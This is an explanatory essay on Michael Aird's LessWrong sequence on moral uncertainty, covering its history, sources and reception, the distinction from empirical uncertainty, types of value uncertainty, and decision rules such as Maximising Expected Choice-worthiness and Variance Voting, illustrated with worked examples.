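# Michael Aird's Moral Uncertainty Sequence

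## The six posts, their sources and their use as an introduction

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral questions, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts of a case. A diner choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry may know how the fish lived and died and which dish will taste better, but not whether a fish's suffering matters morally. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how people ought to choose when they are unsure about such questions.

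A moral theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Examples are utilitarianism, according to which people should bring about the greatest total wellbeing, and a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the results. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A diner who thinks it three times as likely that fish do not matter as that they do has a credence of 0.75 that they don't and 0.25 that they do. Choice-worthiness is how right or wrong an option is according to a particular theory. Fish curry may be slightly more choice-worthy than tofu on a theory that counts only human pleasure, and far less choice-worthy on one that counts fish as well. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. According to expected utility theory, the usual account of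 rational choice when the facts are uncertain, people should pick the option with the highest expected value on a scale of how good each outcome is. Much of the work on moral uncertainty concerns how far this method applies to uncertainty about morality.

Michael Aird wrote *Moral uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2019) to explain this work. It is a "sequence" on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that uses the word for a series of posts with a set reading order. Aird published the six posts between 30 December 2019 and 29 January 2020.

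The reading order begins with *Morality vs related concepts* (2020), where Aird distinguishes moral claims from other claims, such as those about self-interest and rationality. *Moral uncertainty vs related concepts* distinguishes moral uncertainty from related concepts such as empirical uncertainty. In *Moral uncertainty: What kind of 'should' is involved?* Aird asks which sense of "should" people have in mind when they wonder what they should do while morally uncertain. *Value uncertainty* reframes the problem as uncertainty about what a person or group values, partly for readers who reject objective moral facts and partly for people trying to make AI systems act on human values. The fifth post, *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, explains three rules for choosing when moral theories disagree. The last, *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, extends those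 rules to cases where the facts are also uncertain.

### How the sequence grew

Aird wrote the posts in a different order and for a different plan. While working on an article about a new way to think about moral uncertainty, Aird noticed three gaps in what was available on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited resources. No single post gave an explicit overview, with concrete examples, of the main approaches to deciding under moral uncertainty. There was also no easily findable account of how to handle moral and empirical uncertainty together. Finally, nobody had shown in enough detail how to apply sensitivity analysis and value-of-information analysis to moral questions. Both are tools for working out what is most worth learning before a decision. Aird planned a post for each gap.

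The first gap was narrower than it sounds, because three earlier forum posts had addressed the subject. Aird acknowledges them in the original text of the first post, which survives under its original title, *Introduction to moral uncertainty*, and describes most of them as well written but says they either lacked examples or did not cover all the key points. Aird supposed that specialists had left the second gap open because they found the answer obvious. The main aim was to make accessible some ideas that were "mostly buried in the philosophical literature".

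Aird did not claim much authority for the result. In the original text, Aird reports a few days of reading and only one undergraduate unit of formal training in philosophy. The revised text gives the reading time as "several days", and Aird still says there that he or she is not an expert. In both versions, Aird expects to have got some things wrong or put them misleadingly, but not to have made any major, central mistake.

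Said Achmiz, a LessWrong commenter, had expected the first post to introduce moral uncertainty and objected almost at once that it didn't. Aird had instead linked to another page, whose author also assumed that readers understood the concept. Achmiz noted that much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of essays well known on LessWrong, deals with probability and uncertainty about facts, and thought moral uncertainty deserved some of the same treatment. Aird first replied that there was perhaps not much to say about the concept before discussing how to handle it, and that examples would convey it best.

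Kaj Sotala found that reply confusing. Sotala's earlier post, *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, had distinguished uncertainty about how to describe one's values, uncertainty about whether more knowledge would change them, and conflict between parts of one's own mind over which values to endorse. Sotala now argued that the inner conflict calls for psychology more than decision theory, so anyone proposing a method should first explain which type of moral uncertainty it applies to. In the comments on the earlier post, Sotala had made a similar complaint about an academic thesis whose author never seemed to explain what it means to have a "degree of belief" in an ethical theory.

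Aird answered by separating the task of resolving one's uncertainty from the task of acting despite it. The type of uncertainty matters a lot for the first task, while the decision rules belong to the second. Sotala was satisfied with that. It is a weaker answer to Achmiz, because readers told to multiply by a credence in a moral theory still need to know what such a credence is. Aird came to agree that there was a lot to explain. He dropped the word "introduction" from the post's title and narrowed the gap it was meant to fill from the "most important" ideas in the field to the "most prominent" approaches to making decisions. The planned follow-up on what moral uncertainty is grew from one post to at least three, and eventually to four.

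Other readers also prompted changes to the text. One asked for a worked example of Variance Voting, the rule for theories that measure choice-worthiness on scales with no common unit. Aird had found no clear example in the three theses and papers consulted, so Aird constructed one and warned that the section might contain mistakes. In *Morality vs related concepts*, Aird replaced a burrito with a Ferrari after a reader objected that even a perfect utilitarian has to eat.

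The sequence page on LessWrong now lists the four later posts first. The scores below are the vote totals shown on that page.

| Place in reading order | Post | Order of publication | LessWrong score | LessWrong comments | Also on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Morality vs related concepts* | Third | 26 | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | *Moral uncertainty vs related concepts* | Fourth | 26 | 13 | No |
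| 3 | *What kind of 'should' is involved?* | Fifth | 14 | 11 | No |
| 4 | *Value uncertainty* | Sixth | 20 | 3 | No |
| 5 | *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* | First | 21 | 26 | Yes |
| 6 | *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* | Second | 13 | 14 | Yes |

MichaelA "first expanded and then abandoned" the plan after getting busy with other things, according to a note on the LessWrong page. MichaelA also warns there of outdated overviews and of references to a "next post" that no longer fit. The EA Forum's page for the sequence, also called *Moral uncertainty*, has a similar but shorter note and refers readers to LessWrong for the full set.

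Aird did not write everything planned for the sequence, and some references to later posts are misleading. In the introduction on the LessWrong page, Aird still promises a part on which moral questions to study first and how much time and money to spend on them, but never added one. In the first decision post, Aird promises a later post on definitions, though people following the reading order will already have read four posts on concepts. In the EA Forum version of *Morality vs related concepts*, Aird tells readers to expect a next post that exists only on LessWrong. Aird had also thought of writing about whether one can ignore even a very high credence in nihilism because it never affects a decision, and about whether moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) should get extra influence because more might be at stake if it is true. Neither post joined the sequence, nor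 did the separate posts Aird hoped to write on each type of value uncertainty. These gaps matter less because Aird meant each post to be useful on its own.

### What Aird drew on

The main source is William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis on normative uncertainty. Aird acknowledged this from the start, saying in *Introduction to moral uncertainty* that he chose what to cover based primarily on reading it. MacAskill argues for all three decision rules and the conditions for using each, and the longest worked case, about a judge facing a mob, is also his. Aird gives page numbers at the important points, so the post can be used as a guide to the thesis. The objections to simply following one's favourite theory are on pages 20 to 25, the arguments for Variance Voting are on pages 110 to 116, and the procedure for mixed sets of theories, which Aird leaves out, is on pages 117 to 122.

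Because of this dependence, the decision posts give newcomers an introduction to MacAskill's system rather than a survey of the field, and Aird openly presents them that way. The posts link to rival proposals, such as treating the theories as parties to a bargain or as delegates in a parliament, but don't explain them. One reason Aird gives is knowing less about them.

Tarsney's doctoral thesis, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), is the next most important source for the decision rules. It gives a moderate defence of moral hedging, which means weighing the reasons under each theory by how likely the theory is and how strong the reasons are according to that theory. Aird borrows examples from it of why two theories' scales can be hard to compare. Tarsney also criticises two of MacAskill's three rules, and Aird mentions these criticisms but does not discuss them.

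The concept posts use an example from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the bargaining approach. In it, Alice packs waterproofs and the day stays dry. She chose wrongly given the actual weather, but she may have chosen well given what she knew beforehand. MichaelA also draws on a 2017 article by Krister Bykvist for an account of rationality as doing what coheres with one's beliefs and preferences.

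Aird's other sources are more mixed. He takes his definition of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, from Wikipedia. He could not get hold of an earlier thesis by MacAskill, so he takes a passage of it from a forum comment. *Value uncertainty* relies more on forum writers, including Sotala, Justin Shovelain and Stuart Armstrong. Aird describes the post as a new way of sorting other people's ideas, and thanks Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, both of the research group Convergence Analysis, for their comments.

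Aird's sources do not include *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book-length treatment of the subject, because it was published in September 2020, about eight months after his last post. Several of its chapters draw partly on MacAskill's 2014 thesis, as the posts do, so the book and the posts overlap a good deal. Because both draw on MacAskill's work, their agreement on a point is weak evidence that either is right.

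### Readers, and other places to start

The posts had a modest and mostly friendly reception. Their LessWrong scores run from 13 to 26. On the EA Forum, the first post scored 44, about twice its LessWrong score, and the copy of *Morality vs related concepts* scored 19. Aird wrote many of the 84 LessWrong comments himself, to answer questions and announce revisions, so the count makes the audience look larger than it was.

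The comments are decent evidence that the explanations were clear and not badly wrong, at least to the few people who replied. A graduate student in ethics reported that *Morality vs related concepts* largely matched their own understanding of the terms and expected it to be useful as a reference, but had reservations about its treatment of rationality and decision theory. On the EA Forum, adamShimi was glad to have learned from it what axiology is (the study of what is good or valuable). One commenter on the first decision post thought they liked the post but rejected the approaches in it. Nobody tested whether readers could apply the rules afterwards.

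There is little evidence that people kept using the sequence as an introduction. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has an entry for the first post, *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* (2020). LessWrong's topic page, *Moral uncertainty*, lists *Value uncertainty* among its posts, but the explanation at the top of the page does not obviously draw on Aird. It treats moral uncertainty as a property of an agent with an "uncertain utility function", and its example is an agent for whom the value of eating cake depends on who shot John F. Kennedy. Such listings show that someone thought the posts relevant, but not that newcomers start with them.

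Readers also have more choice of introductions than they had in January 2020. The book by MacAskill and colleagues is the fullest statement of the approach Aird was summarising, and Fin Moorhouse has written a summary of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decision-making under uncertainty is the better starting point for the academic debate and its literature. Aird's posts remain useful for their small worked examples, with every multiplication written out. Most people may not need all the posts. In the original version of the first one, Aird guessed that the simplest of the three rules, which applies expected value directly to moral theories, gives non-specialists nearly all the practical benefit, and he left it to them whether to skip the other two.

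## What moral uncertainty is and how it differs from empirical uncertainty

In *Value uncertainty* and elsewhere, Aird contrasts the empirical question of whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction with the moral question of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters. He uses these examples because someone could know exactly how a war would unfold and still not know how much its effects on future people should count.

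Aird relies on such examples instead of a strict definition. Another example, in the comments on his post about "should" (originally titled *What do we mean by "moral uncertainty"?*), shows that someone can be unsure what she ought to do without being morally uncertain. She may be certain that violating rights is the only kind of wrong, but not know which of several actions is least likely to violate any, so all of her uncertainty is empirical.

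### Where the line blurs

Aird tests the distinction on the question of whether fish are conscious. It looks empirical, and biologists can study how fish respond to injury. But people who ask it may not know exactly what they mean by "conscious", and may want to know whether fish are conscious in a way that matters morally. To answer that, they need a view about which kinds of consciousness matter, and new evidence can change that view. For example, someone might think that any animal that avoids painful stimuli has the kind that matters, then learn that some extremely simple organisms do this automatically and decide that avoidance isn't enough.

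Aird concludes that the distinction between moral and empirical uncertainty is often unclear. If moral facts are a kind of natural fact, as moral naturalists believe, he thinks there may be no distinction at all. He also argues that people don't need to distinguish the two to decide what to do. Philosophers modelled many of the rules for handling moral uncertainty on the standard method for handling empirical uncertainty, so a single calculation can include both.

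People seem to resolve moral and empirical uncertainty in different ways. A person would read studies to find out how fish react to pain, but would reflect on ethics to find out what we owe them. Aird replies that the difference depends on what each question is about, not on whether it is labelled "moral" or "empirical". He is partly right, because the label is a crude guide to method. Fish biologists and experts on nuclear war both study empirical questions, but they work in very different ways. Still, people can use the label to tell whether more observation could settle a question. Someone who wonders about fish would do well to separate how fish behave from what would make their experiences important. Otherwise they may keep reading studies to answer a moral question that studies can't settle.

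### Related kinds of uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is one part of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what people ought to do for any reason, including self-interest. A person may be sure that morality favours giving £1,000 to charity but unsure how much weight to give their own interest in keeping the money.

Decision-theoretic uncertainty is uncertainty about how to get from beliefs and preferences to a choice. The usual example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the closed box if they expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if they expected the player to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people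 who do that nearly always find the million. A player who wants only money and knows all of this may still not know which theory to follow.

Metaethical uncertainty is uncertainty about the nature of morality, such as whether objective moral facts exist. Aird found no detailed account of how to make decisions under it, and suggests using much the same rules as for moral uncertainty.

Metanormative uncertainty is uncertainty about how to make decisions under moral uncertainty. Someone torn between several moral theories might not know whether to follow the most likely one or to give each some weight. This could lead to an infinite regress. If people need a rule for choosing between moral theories, they seem to need another for choosing between the rules, then a third for choosing between those, and so on. Aird only refers readers to other people's work on the problem. The philosopher Brian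 Weatherson thinks the regress defeats the project of finding rules for acting under moral uncertainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two replies. Andrew Sepielli argues that accounting for more of one's uncertainty may be better than accounting for less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell shows that, under some moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules come to agree about the options at higher levels. As a simplified example, suppose one rule puts option X eight points ahead of option Y, and another puts it two points behind. At the next level, one rule gives the verdict favouring X three-quarters of the weight, and its rival gives it one-quarter. X then leads by 5.5 points on one rule and by 0.5 on the other, so the agent can choose X without knowing which rule is right. The example assumes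 that the rules' points are comparable, which a sceptic could reject.

People can also confuse moral uncertainty with moral pluralism, the view that several basic values or principles are all correct. Aird's example is Alan, who fully believes in a theory that combines utilitarianism with Kantianism, an ethics of duties that hold regardless of results. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in Kantianism may keep the same promises as Alan and give the same amount to charity. But she thinks one of the two theories is probably mistaken, and a good argument for Kantianism might raise her credence in it to 0.7. Alan has no separate credences to adjust, and he needs no rule for moral uncertainty because his theory already specifies how to combine the two sets of considerations. There is also no straightforward way to ask how much he would gain by learning which theory is true.

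Aird adds that Alan could still be morally uncertain between versions of his combined theory if he is unsure how Kantian the mixture should be. People can also be partly pluralist. For example, someone with one-third credence in each of utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics could move to two-thirds credence in a mixture of utilitarianism and Kantianism, and keep one-third in virtue ethics.

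### Which "should"?

When morally uncertain people ask what they should do, they may be asking what is in fact right or what makes sense given their beliefs. William MacAskill uses the case of Susan, a doctor, to argue that they need an answer to the second question. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial would save her but leave her with half the welfare of a healthy person, while giving it to Charlotte would cure her completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive with slightly less than half their normal welfare. She thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare, and she has no time to find out more.

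The table puts illustrative numbers on the case, with 100 for full health and 49 for "slightly less than half".

| Option | Value if chimpanzees don't count | Value if chimpanzees count equally | Average, at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| C: give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

MacAskill stipulates that chimpanzees count equally, so C is the right choice. But Susan can't act on the advice to do what is right, because she doesn't know what that is. Both A and C risk a serious wrong, while B is at worst slightly wrong. MacAskill thinks Susan would be reckless not to choose B, even though she can be certain that it isn't the best option. If that is correct, there must be a sense of "should" that depends on her beliefs.

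The case is modelled on one by Frank Jackson in which the uncertainty is purely factual. In MacAskill and colleagues' version, a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Each of two drugs would cure one condition and kill a patient with the other, and a third drug would almost cure either. Most people agree that the doctor should prescribe the third drug. Aird thinks it would be strange to accept a belief-relative "should" for the doctor and reject it for Susan, especially when people often can't tell which kind of uncertainty they face.

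Weatherson accepts that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs about the facts, but denies that it depends on their beliefs about basic moral principles. On this view Jackson's doctor should play safe, but Susan should give Charlotte the whole vial. Weatherson's main argument is that good people are motivated by things that matter, such as a patient's suffering. Someone who hedges between moral theories is instead trying to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetish. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, similarly denies that someone who believes an act is morally required has a reason to hold back because they see a small chance that it is deeply wrong.

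This view is most attractive when people's moral beliefs are terrible. A psychopath may sincerely think a killing spree is the best thing to do, but it would be odd to say that he ought, in any sense, to go on one. MacAskill answered this in an earlier thesis by using the credences a person's evidence justifies instead of the ones they have. The psychopath should then revise his beliefs. That seems a good answer, although it makes the "should" depend less on what people actually believe, which makes it harder for them to apply.

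Weatherson's view has its own serious problem when people's factual beliefs depend on their moral ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* argues that views like Weatherson's will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be worse than an alternative. In an invented example, a woman thinks it equally likely that only human suffering matters and that only animal suffering does. An adviser, who she is sure knows which group matters, has set up two buttons. The large one relieves ten units of suffering for the group that doesn't matter, and the small one relieves one unit for the group that does. She can be certain that the small button is better. But suppose that in fact only humans matter. If she evaluates the buttons using that truth and her 50% credence that each one helps humans, the large button has an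 expected value of 5 and the small one 0.5. She would press the wrong button because she ignored how her beliefs about the buttons depend on her moral beliefs.

Aird had only skimmed Weatherson's paper and doesn't engage with the argument about motives. His main complaint is that an objective "should" gives people nothing to act on, though he grants that it could still give them a reason to learn more about morality. He also argues that the blurred line between moral and empirical questions counts against Weatherson's view. This is only partly right, because two things can differ in important ways even if there are borderline cases. But anyone who treats the two kinds of uncertainty so differently needs to explain how to handle borderline cases such as fish. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, defends the parallel more directly, arguing that the apparent differences come from particular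 features of the examples.

Aird also asks whether the belief-relative "should" is rational or moral. He thinks a rational "should" probably works, because people can ask what it makes sense to do given their moral beliefs and their wish to act well. He is less sure about a moral "should", partly because he found no clear explanation of what it would be. He suspects, with low confidence, that the dispute is merely verbal, and notes that MacAskill, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt all made progress without settling it. The book by MacAskill and colleagues is closer to the rational reading, since it calls one option more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it.

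The choice between a moral and a rational "should" affects questions of blame, so it isn't entirely a matter of wording. Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't. This is a strong objection to a moral "should" but a weaker one to a rational "should", because people can act rationally on dreadful beliefs and still deserve blame.

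### Uncertainty without objective moral facts

Susan's case seems to assume that there is a fact about how much chimpanzees count. In *Value uncertainty*, Aird suggests that readers who reject such facts ask instead what a person or group values, or would value under certain conditions. By values he means what people really care about, not the theory they endorse. For example, he roughly identifies as a classical utilitarian but admits to caring about things other than total wellbeing.

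He distinguishes four types of value uncertainty and two situations that only look like it.

| Situation | What is in doubt | Aird's example | How to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | What someone values now | Garry Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue. Did he value losing, or did he not know how to win? | Learn about the person's abilities, beliefs and rationality, and observe them in other circumstances |
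| Informational | What someone would value if they knew more | Betty doesn't value the wellbeing of octopuses, but would if she learned more about their neurology and behaviour | Work out which facts or experiences would matter most, and perhaps provide them |
| Predictive | What someone will value in future | People near the end of life care more about good friends and less about large networks | Use ordinary forecasting methods, such as looking at how similar people changed |
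| Idealised | What someone would value after ideal reflection | A person who approves of past extensions of moral concern might extend it further | Learn, reflect, and forecast what the person would say after much more thought |
| Value conflict | Nothing, but the person's values clash | Dana values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting rights | Reflect on the conflict, weight each value by how important it feels, or accept having both |
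| Merely professed uncertainty | Nothing, because the person is pretending | Eric feigns doubt so that others will be more open to his views | Respond as one would to possible lying or manipulation |

Present uncertainty arises because different values can explain the same behaviour. More observation doesn't always help, because some behaviour, such as breathing, is common to nearly everyone, whatever they value. Informational uncertainty covers only changes from better knowledge or beliefs, whereas predictive uncertainty also covers changes caused by misinformation, hormones or the example of attractive people. Aird also urges caution about teaching people new facts to see how their values respond, because doing so changes those values as well as revealing them.

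Dana's position is close to Alan's, because neither is in doubt about what to value. Kaj Sotala counted conflict between parts of the mind as a kind of moral uncertainty, and Aird's separation of such conflict from moral uncertainty seems an improvement. If Dana tried to discover which value she "really" holds, she would be looking for something that doesn't exist. She could still use the decision rules for moral uncertainty if the weights stood for importance rather than credence.

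The scheme works best for subjectivists, who believe that moral truth depends on someone's judgement. If it depends on a person's own values, learning what they value is a way to learn what is right. Aird is less sure how the scheme helps noncognitivists, who think moral sentences are neither true nor false, or error theorists, who think such sentences are meant to state facts but always fail to. Even so, he says, they shouldn't be completely certain of their position, so they still have reason to consider what would follow if they were wrong. Realists can use the scheme too, because under most plausible moral theories people should care about what others value. Aird's interest came largely from AI alignment, where researchers who want AI systems to act on human values need to recognise and resolve these uncertainties.

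### Gloor's objection

In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), Lukas Gloor questions whether moral uncertainty fits comfortably with moral realism. Realists believe in a moral reality independent of what anyone thinks. On his account, to be morally uncertain is to have an unclear view of that reality, and he asks how anyone with such a view can be confident that it exists.

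A realist might answer that some moral truths are self-evident, such as that torturing innocent children is wrong, and that others may be unknowable. Gloor finds the idea of unknowable moral facts unintelligible and adds that they would make no practical difference. A more modest realist could claim only the self-evident truths and stay unsure whether there are others. Gloor would grant this but wouldn't call it realism, because a few self-evident truths aren't enough to settle open questions such as how to compare populations of different sizes.

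The most interesting reply compares moral truth to a large grey animal behind the bushes. Someone can be sure the animal is there without knowing whether it is an elephant, a hippo or a rhino. Early chemists and mathematicians were likewise studying something real before they understood it. Gloor answers that chemistry and mathematics have accepted methods for telling what counts as knowledge, while moral philosophers still disagree about the foundations. In morality, there may be nothing more definite to find. He thinks confident realism would need evidence that careful thinkers would reach the same moral conclusions under ideal conditions, and he doesn't expect them to.

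The lack of agreed methods is a good reason to doubt realism, but it doesn't show that confidence in realism requires a clear idea of the answers. A realist might have general reasons to think that moral questions have answers, just as people can know that a crime has a culprit before they have a suspect. Gloor's conclusion also depends on using "realism" only for views with practical consequences for effective altruists. In the comments, he explains that he is arguing against confident realism, not moral uncertainty, which he considers useful but imprecise.

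He proposes three concepts to replace the concept of moral uncertainty. Some people are deferring to moral reflection, meaning they are unsure what their idealised values are. Others have under-defined values, so there may be no complete set of values for them to discover. Others are metaethically uncertain, and may choose to act as if moral realism were true in case it is.

Most of Aird's scheme still holds. He tried to stay neutral about moral realism, and he already treats metaethical uncertainty as a separate kind. His idealised value uncertainty is also very close to Gloor's first concept. Gloor wrote that he knew of little discussion of what moral uncertainty could mean for anti-realists, but *Value uncertainty* is an early attempt to explain it.

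Under-defined values are harder for Aird to accommodate. He has no category for cases where a person has no definite idealised values to discover, although he doesn't believe that people have neat, consistent values and says that their idealised values may be impossible to work out in practice. If a person could reflect carefully twice and reach different values each time, with no reason to prefer either result, it would be a mistake to treat their idealised values as an unknown fact. Some of what Aird calls idealised uncertainty may therefore belong with the look-alikes, and more reflection wouldn't resolve it. The person would have to choose what to value, or leave the question open.

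## Choosing between options when moral theories disagree

Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry, and would enjoy the fish about twice as much. He has a credence of 0.25 in T1, a form of utilitarianism on which a unit of human pleasure counts for ten times as much as a unit of fish pleasure. He has a credence of 0.75 in T2, which treats human pleasure the same way but gives fish pleasure no weight. Aird supposes that the fish curry would reduce fish pleasure by 1,000 units, which counts as −100 under T1, and would give Devon 10 units of pleasure. The tofu curry would harm no fish and give him 5.

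| Option | Choice-worthiness on T1 (credence 0.25) | Choice-worthiness on T2 (credence 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 |

Aird uses this case, with the facts treated as certain, to compare rules for acting under moral uncertainty.

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory: do whatever is best according to the theory one finds most likely. Devon finds T2 most likely, so under this rule he should buy the fish. Aird objects that this ignores the stakes. Buying the fish is better by 5 units if T2 is true and worse by 95 if T1 is true. The advice would be the same even if his credence in T1 were 0.49 and the stakes on T1 were a thousand times those on T2.

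The rule also gives odd results when people divide their credence among many theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.01 in each of 98 theories on which option A is best and B is worst, and 0.02 in a single theory on which B is best and A is worst. My Favourite Theory recommends B, although the person is 98% sure that A is better. An obvious fix is to choose the option most likely to be best, a rule called My Favourite Option. But under that rule Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, could never split the drug, because she knows that splitting it isn't best on either view.

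### Weighing credence by stakes

Maximising Expected Choice-worthiness (MEC) takes the stakes into account. The expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of A according to that theory, and the sum runs over all the theories. For Devon:

- Fish curry: (0.25 × −90) + (0.75 × 10) = −15
- Tofu curry: (0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × 5) = 5

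So Devon should buy the tofu, although he thinks the fish is probably better. The result doesn't depend much on his exact credences, because with these scores tofu comes out ahead whenever his credence in T1 is above 0.05.

People can also use the idea without numbers. Aird's example is Clara, who thinks utilitarianism is probably right and that a certain lie would do slightly more good than harm. She might still tell the truth, because she finds it plausible that lying is deeply wrong. Aird reasons similarly about his own diet. He puts the probability that many animals matter morally between 10% and 90%, and thinks even 10% is enough to justify being vegetarian. He is unsure about strict veganism by the same reasoning, because it would take some time and money away from his work on the long-term future.

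The main argument for MEC is that people already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, and that people wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule because philosophers often treated it as the default but had given few positive arguments for it.

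A rule that responds to high stakes can also let an improbable theory determine the choice. Suppose Devon has a credence of one in 10,000 in a theory on which eating tofu is a million units worse than eating fish. That theory lowers tofu's expected score relative to fish by 100 units, which is five times tofu's lead. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It gets worse if any theory has infinite stakes, as a theory on which murder is absolutely forbidden might. An option could then be infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, which would leave its expected choice-worthiness undefined.

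MacAskill and colleagues reply that expected value theory has the same trouble with empirical uncertainty, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One standard solution is to limit how good or bad anything can be. But some credible moral theories have no such limit, because on them each extra happy life adds as much value as the last. Someone who uses MEC has to include those theories unless they have zero credence in them.

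Another solution is to ignore possibilities one knows to be false. For example, a person can know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for a wallet is lying. But Baker argues that people can't similarly know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, given that philosophers as serious as Kant believed in absolute prohibitions.

Baker grants that MEC could be fanatical and still be correct, but thinks fanaticism makes it much less plausible than its rivals. This seems right as a criticism of MEC as a general theory. Fanaticism is less of a worry in cases like Devon's, where the high-stakes theory has a credence of one in four. But the formula has no cut-off below which a credence is too small to count, so people who want one have to choose it themselves.

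### Theories without a common scale

Devon can use MEC because his two theories are cardinal and comparable. They are cardinal because each measures how much better one option is than another, as well as ranking them. They are comparable because Devon's pleasure has the same value on both, which determines how to convert between their units.

Many theories lack one or both of these features. A Kantian theory may be only ordinal, ranking lying below honesty without measuring how far below. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, while preference utilitarianism holds that only satisfied and frustrated preferences do. Both are cardinal, but it is unclear how much pleasure would make up for a frustrated preference of a given strength.

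Aird follows MacAskill in matching the rule to the information available.

| The person's theories | Rule |
|---|---|
| All cardinal and comparable | MEC |
| All cardinal but not comparable | Variance Voting |
| All ordinal | Borda Rule |
| A mixture | A hybrid procedure |

The exchange rate can decide the outcome. If a unit on T2 were worth seven units on T1, the fish curry would score 70 on T2 and the tofu 35. The expected scores would then be 30 for fish and 27.5 for tofu, so Devon should buy the fish. Multiplying all of T2's scores by seven doesn't change its ranking or the relative size of its gaps, so nothing in T2 itself shows which set of numbers is right.

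Baker describes how MacAskill and colleagues try to solve the problem of the missing exchange rate in their book. They propose a universal scale of choice-worthiness that many theories share. On this scale, the version of T2 with scores seven times as high is a different theory, with the same verdicts and explanations but higher stakes. Another version would have stakes a billion times as high. Baker thinks people have little basis except raw intuition for rejecting such versions, so this solution makes fanaticism harder to avoid.

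Makins suggests using the chooser's own desires as the common scale. Devon would ask how strongly he would want the fish curry if T1 were true, and how strongly if T2 were true. He can compare the two because both desires are his own, and an extreme theory can influence him only as much as he would care if it were true. The drawback is that the result depends on how much he cares about morality. If he would hardly mind hurting fish even if it were seriously wrong, the calculation may favor the curry.

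### Variance Voting

MacAskill proposes rescaling cardinal theories whose units can't be compared, so that none has more influence just because its numbers are bigger. His aim, which he calls the "principle of equal say," is to give theories with equal credence equal weight in the decision.

His example is a choice between total utilitarianism, on which the sum of everyone's wellbeing matters, and average utilitarianism, on which the average matters. Suppose someone arbitrarily sets the exchange rate so that the two agree about worlds containing one person. The stakes will then be far higher on the total view in almost every real decision about population, so that view will determine the choice. If the person instead, just as arbitrarily, makes them agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine nearly every choice.

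In Variance Voting, a person first finds the mean and standard deviation of each theory's scores across the available options. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory the same spread. The person then weights the new scores by credence and adds them up for each option, as in MEC.

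The calculations here are not from Aird's own worked example, which extends Devon's choice of meals. On T1, the fish and tofu curries score −90 and 5. The mean is −42.5 and both scores are 47.5 away from it, so they become −1 and +1. On T2, the scores of 10 and 5 have a mean of 7.5 and are both 2.5 away from it, so they become +1 and −1. The weighted totals are:

- Fish curry: (0.25 × −1) + (0.75 × 1) = 0.5
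- Tofu curry: (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × −1) = −0.5

Under Variance Voting, the answer changes, and Devon should buy the fish. With only two options, the rescaling always gives each theory's preferred option +1 and the other −1, however large the gap was. So when two theories disagree about two options, Variance Voting always gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory. Devon shouldn't use Variance Voting here, because his theories are comparable, but the example shows how much information the rescaling removes.

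With more options, the rule can lead to a compromise. Suppose the menu also has a vegetable stew that scores 9 on both theories and that Devon would enjoy almost as much as the fish.

| Option | Rescaled score on T1 | Rescaled score on T2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −1.41 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Tofu curry | 0.66 | −1.39 | −0.88 |
| Vegetable stew | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The stew wins, although the fish curry is still slightly better on the theory Devon favours.

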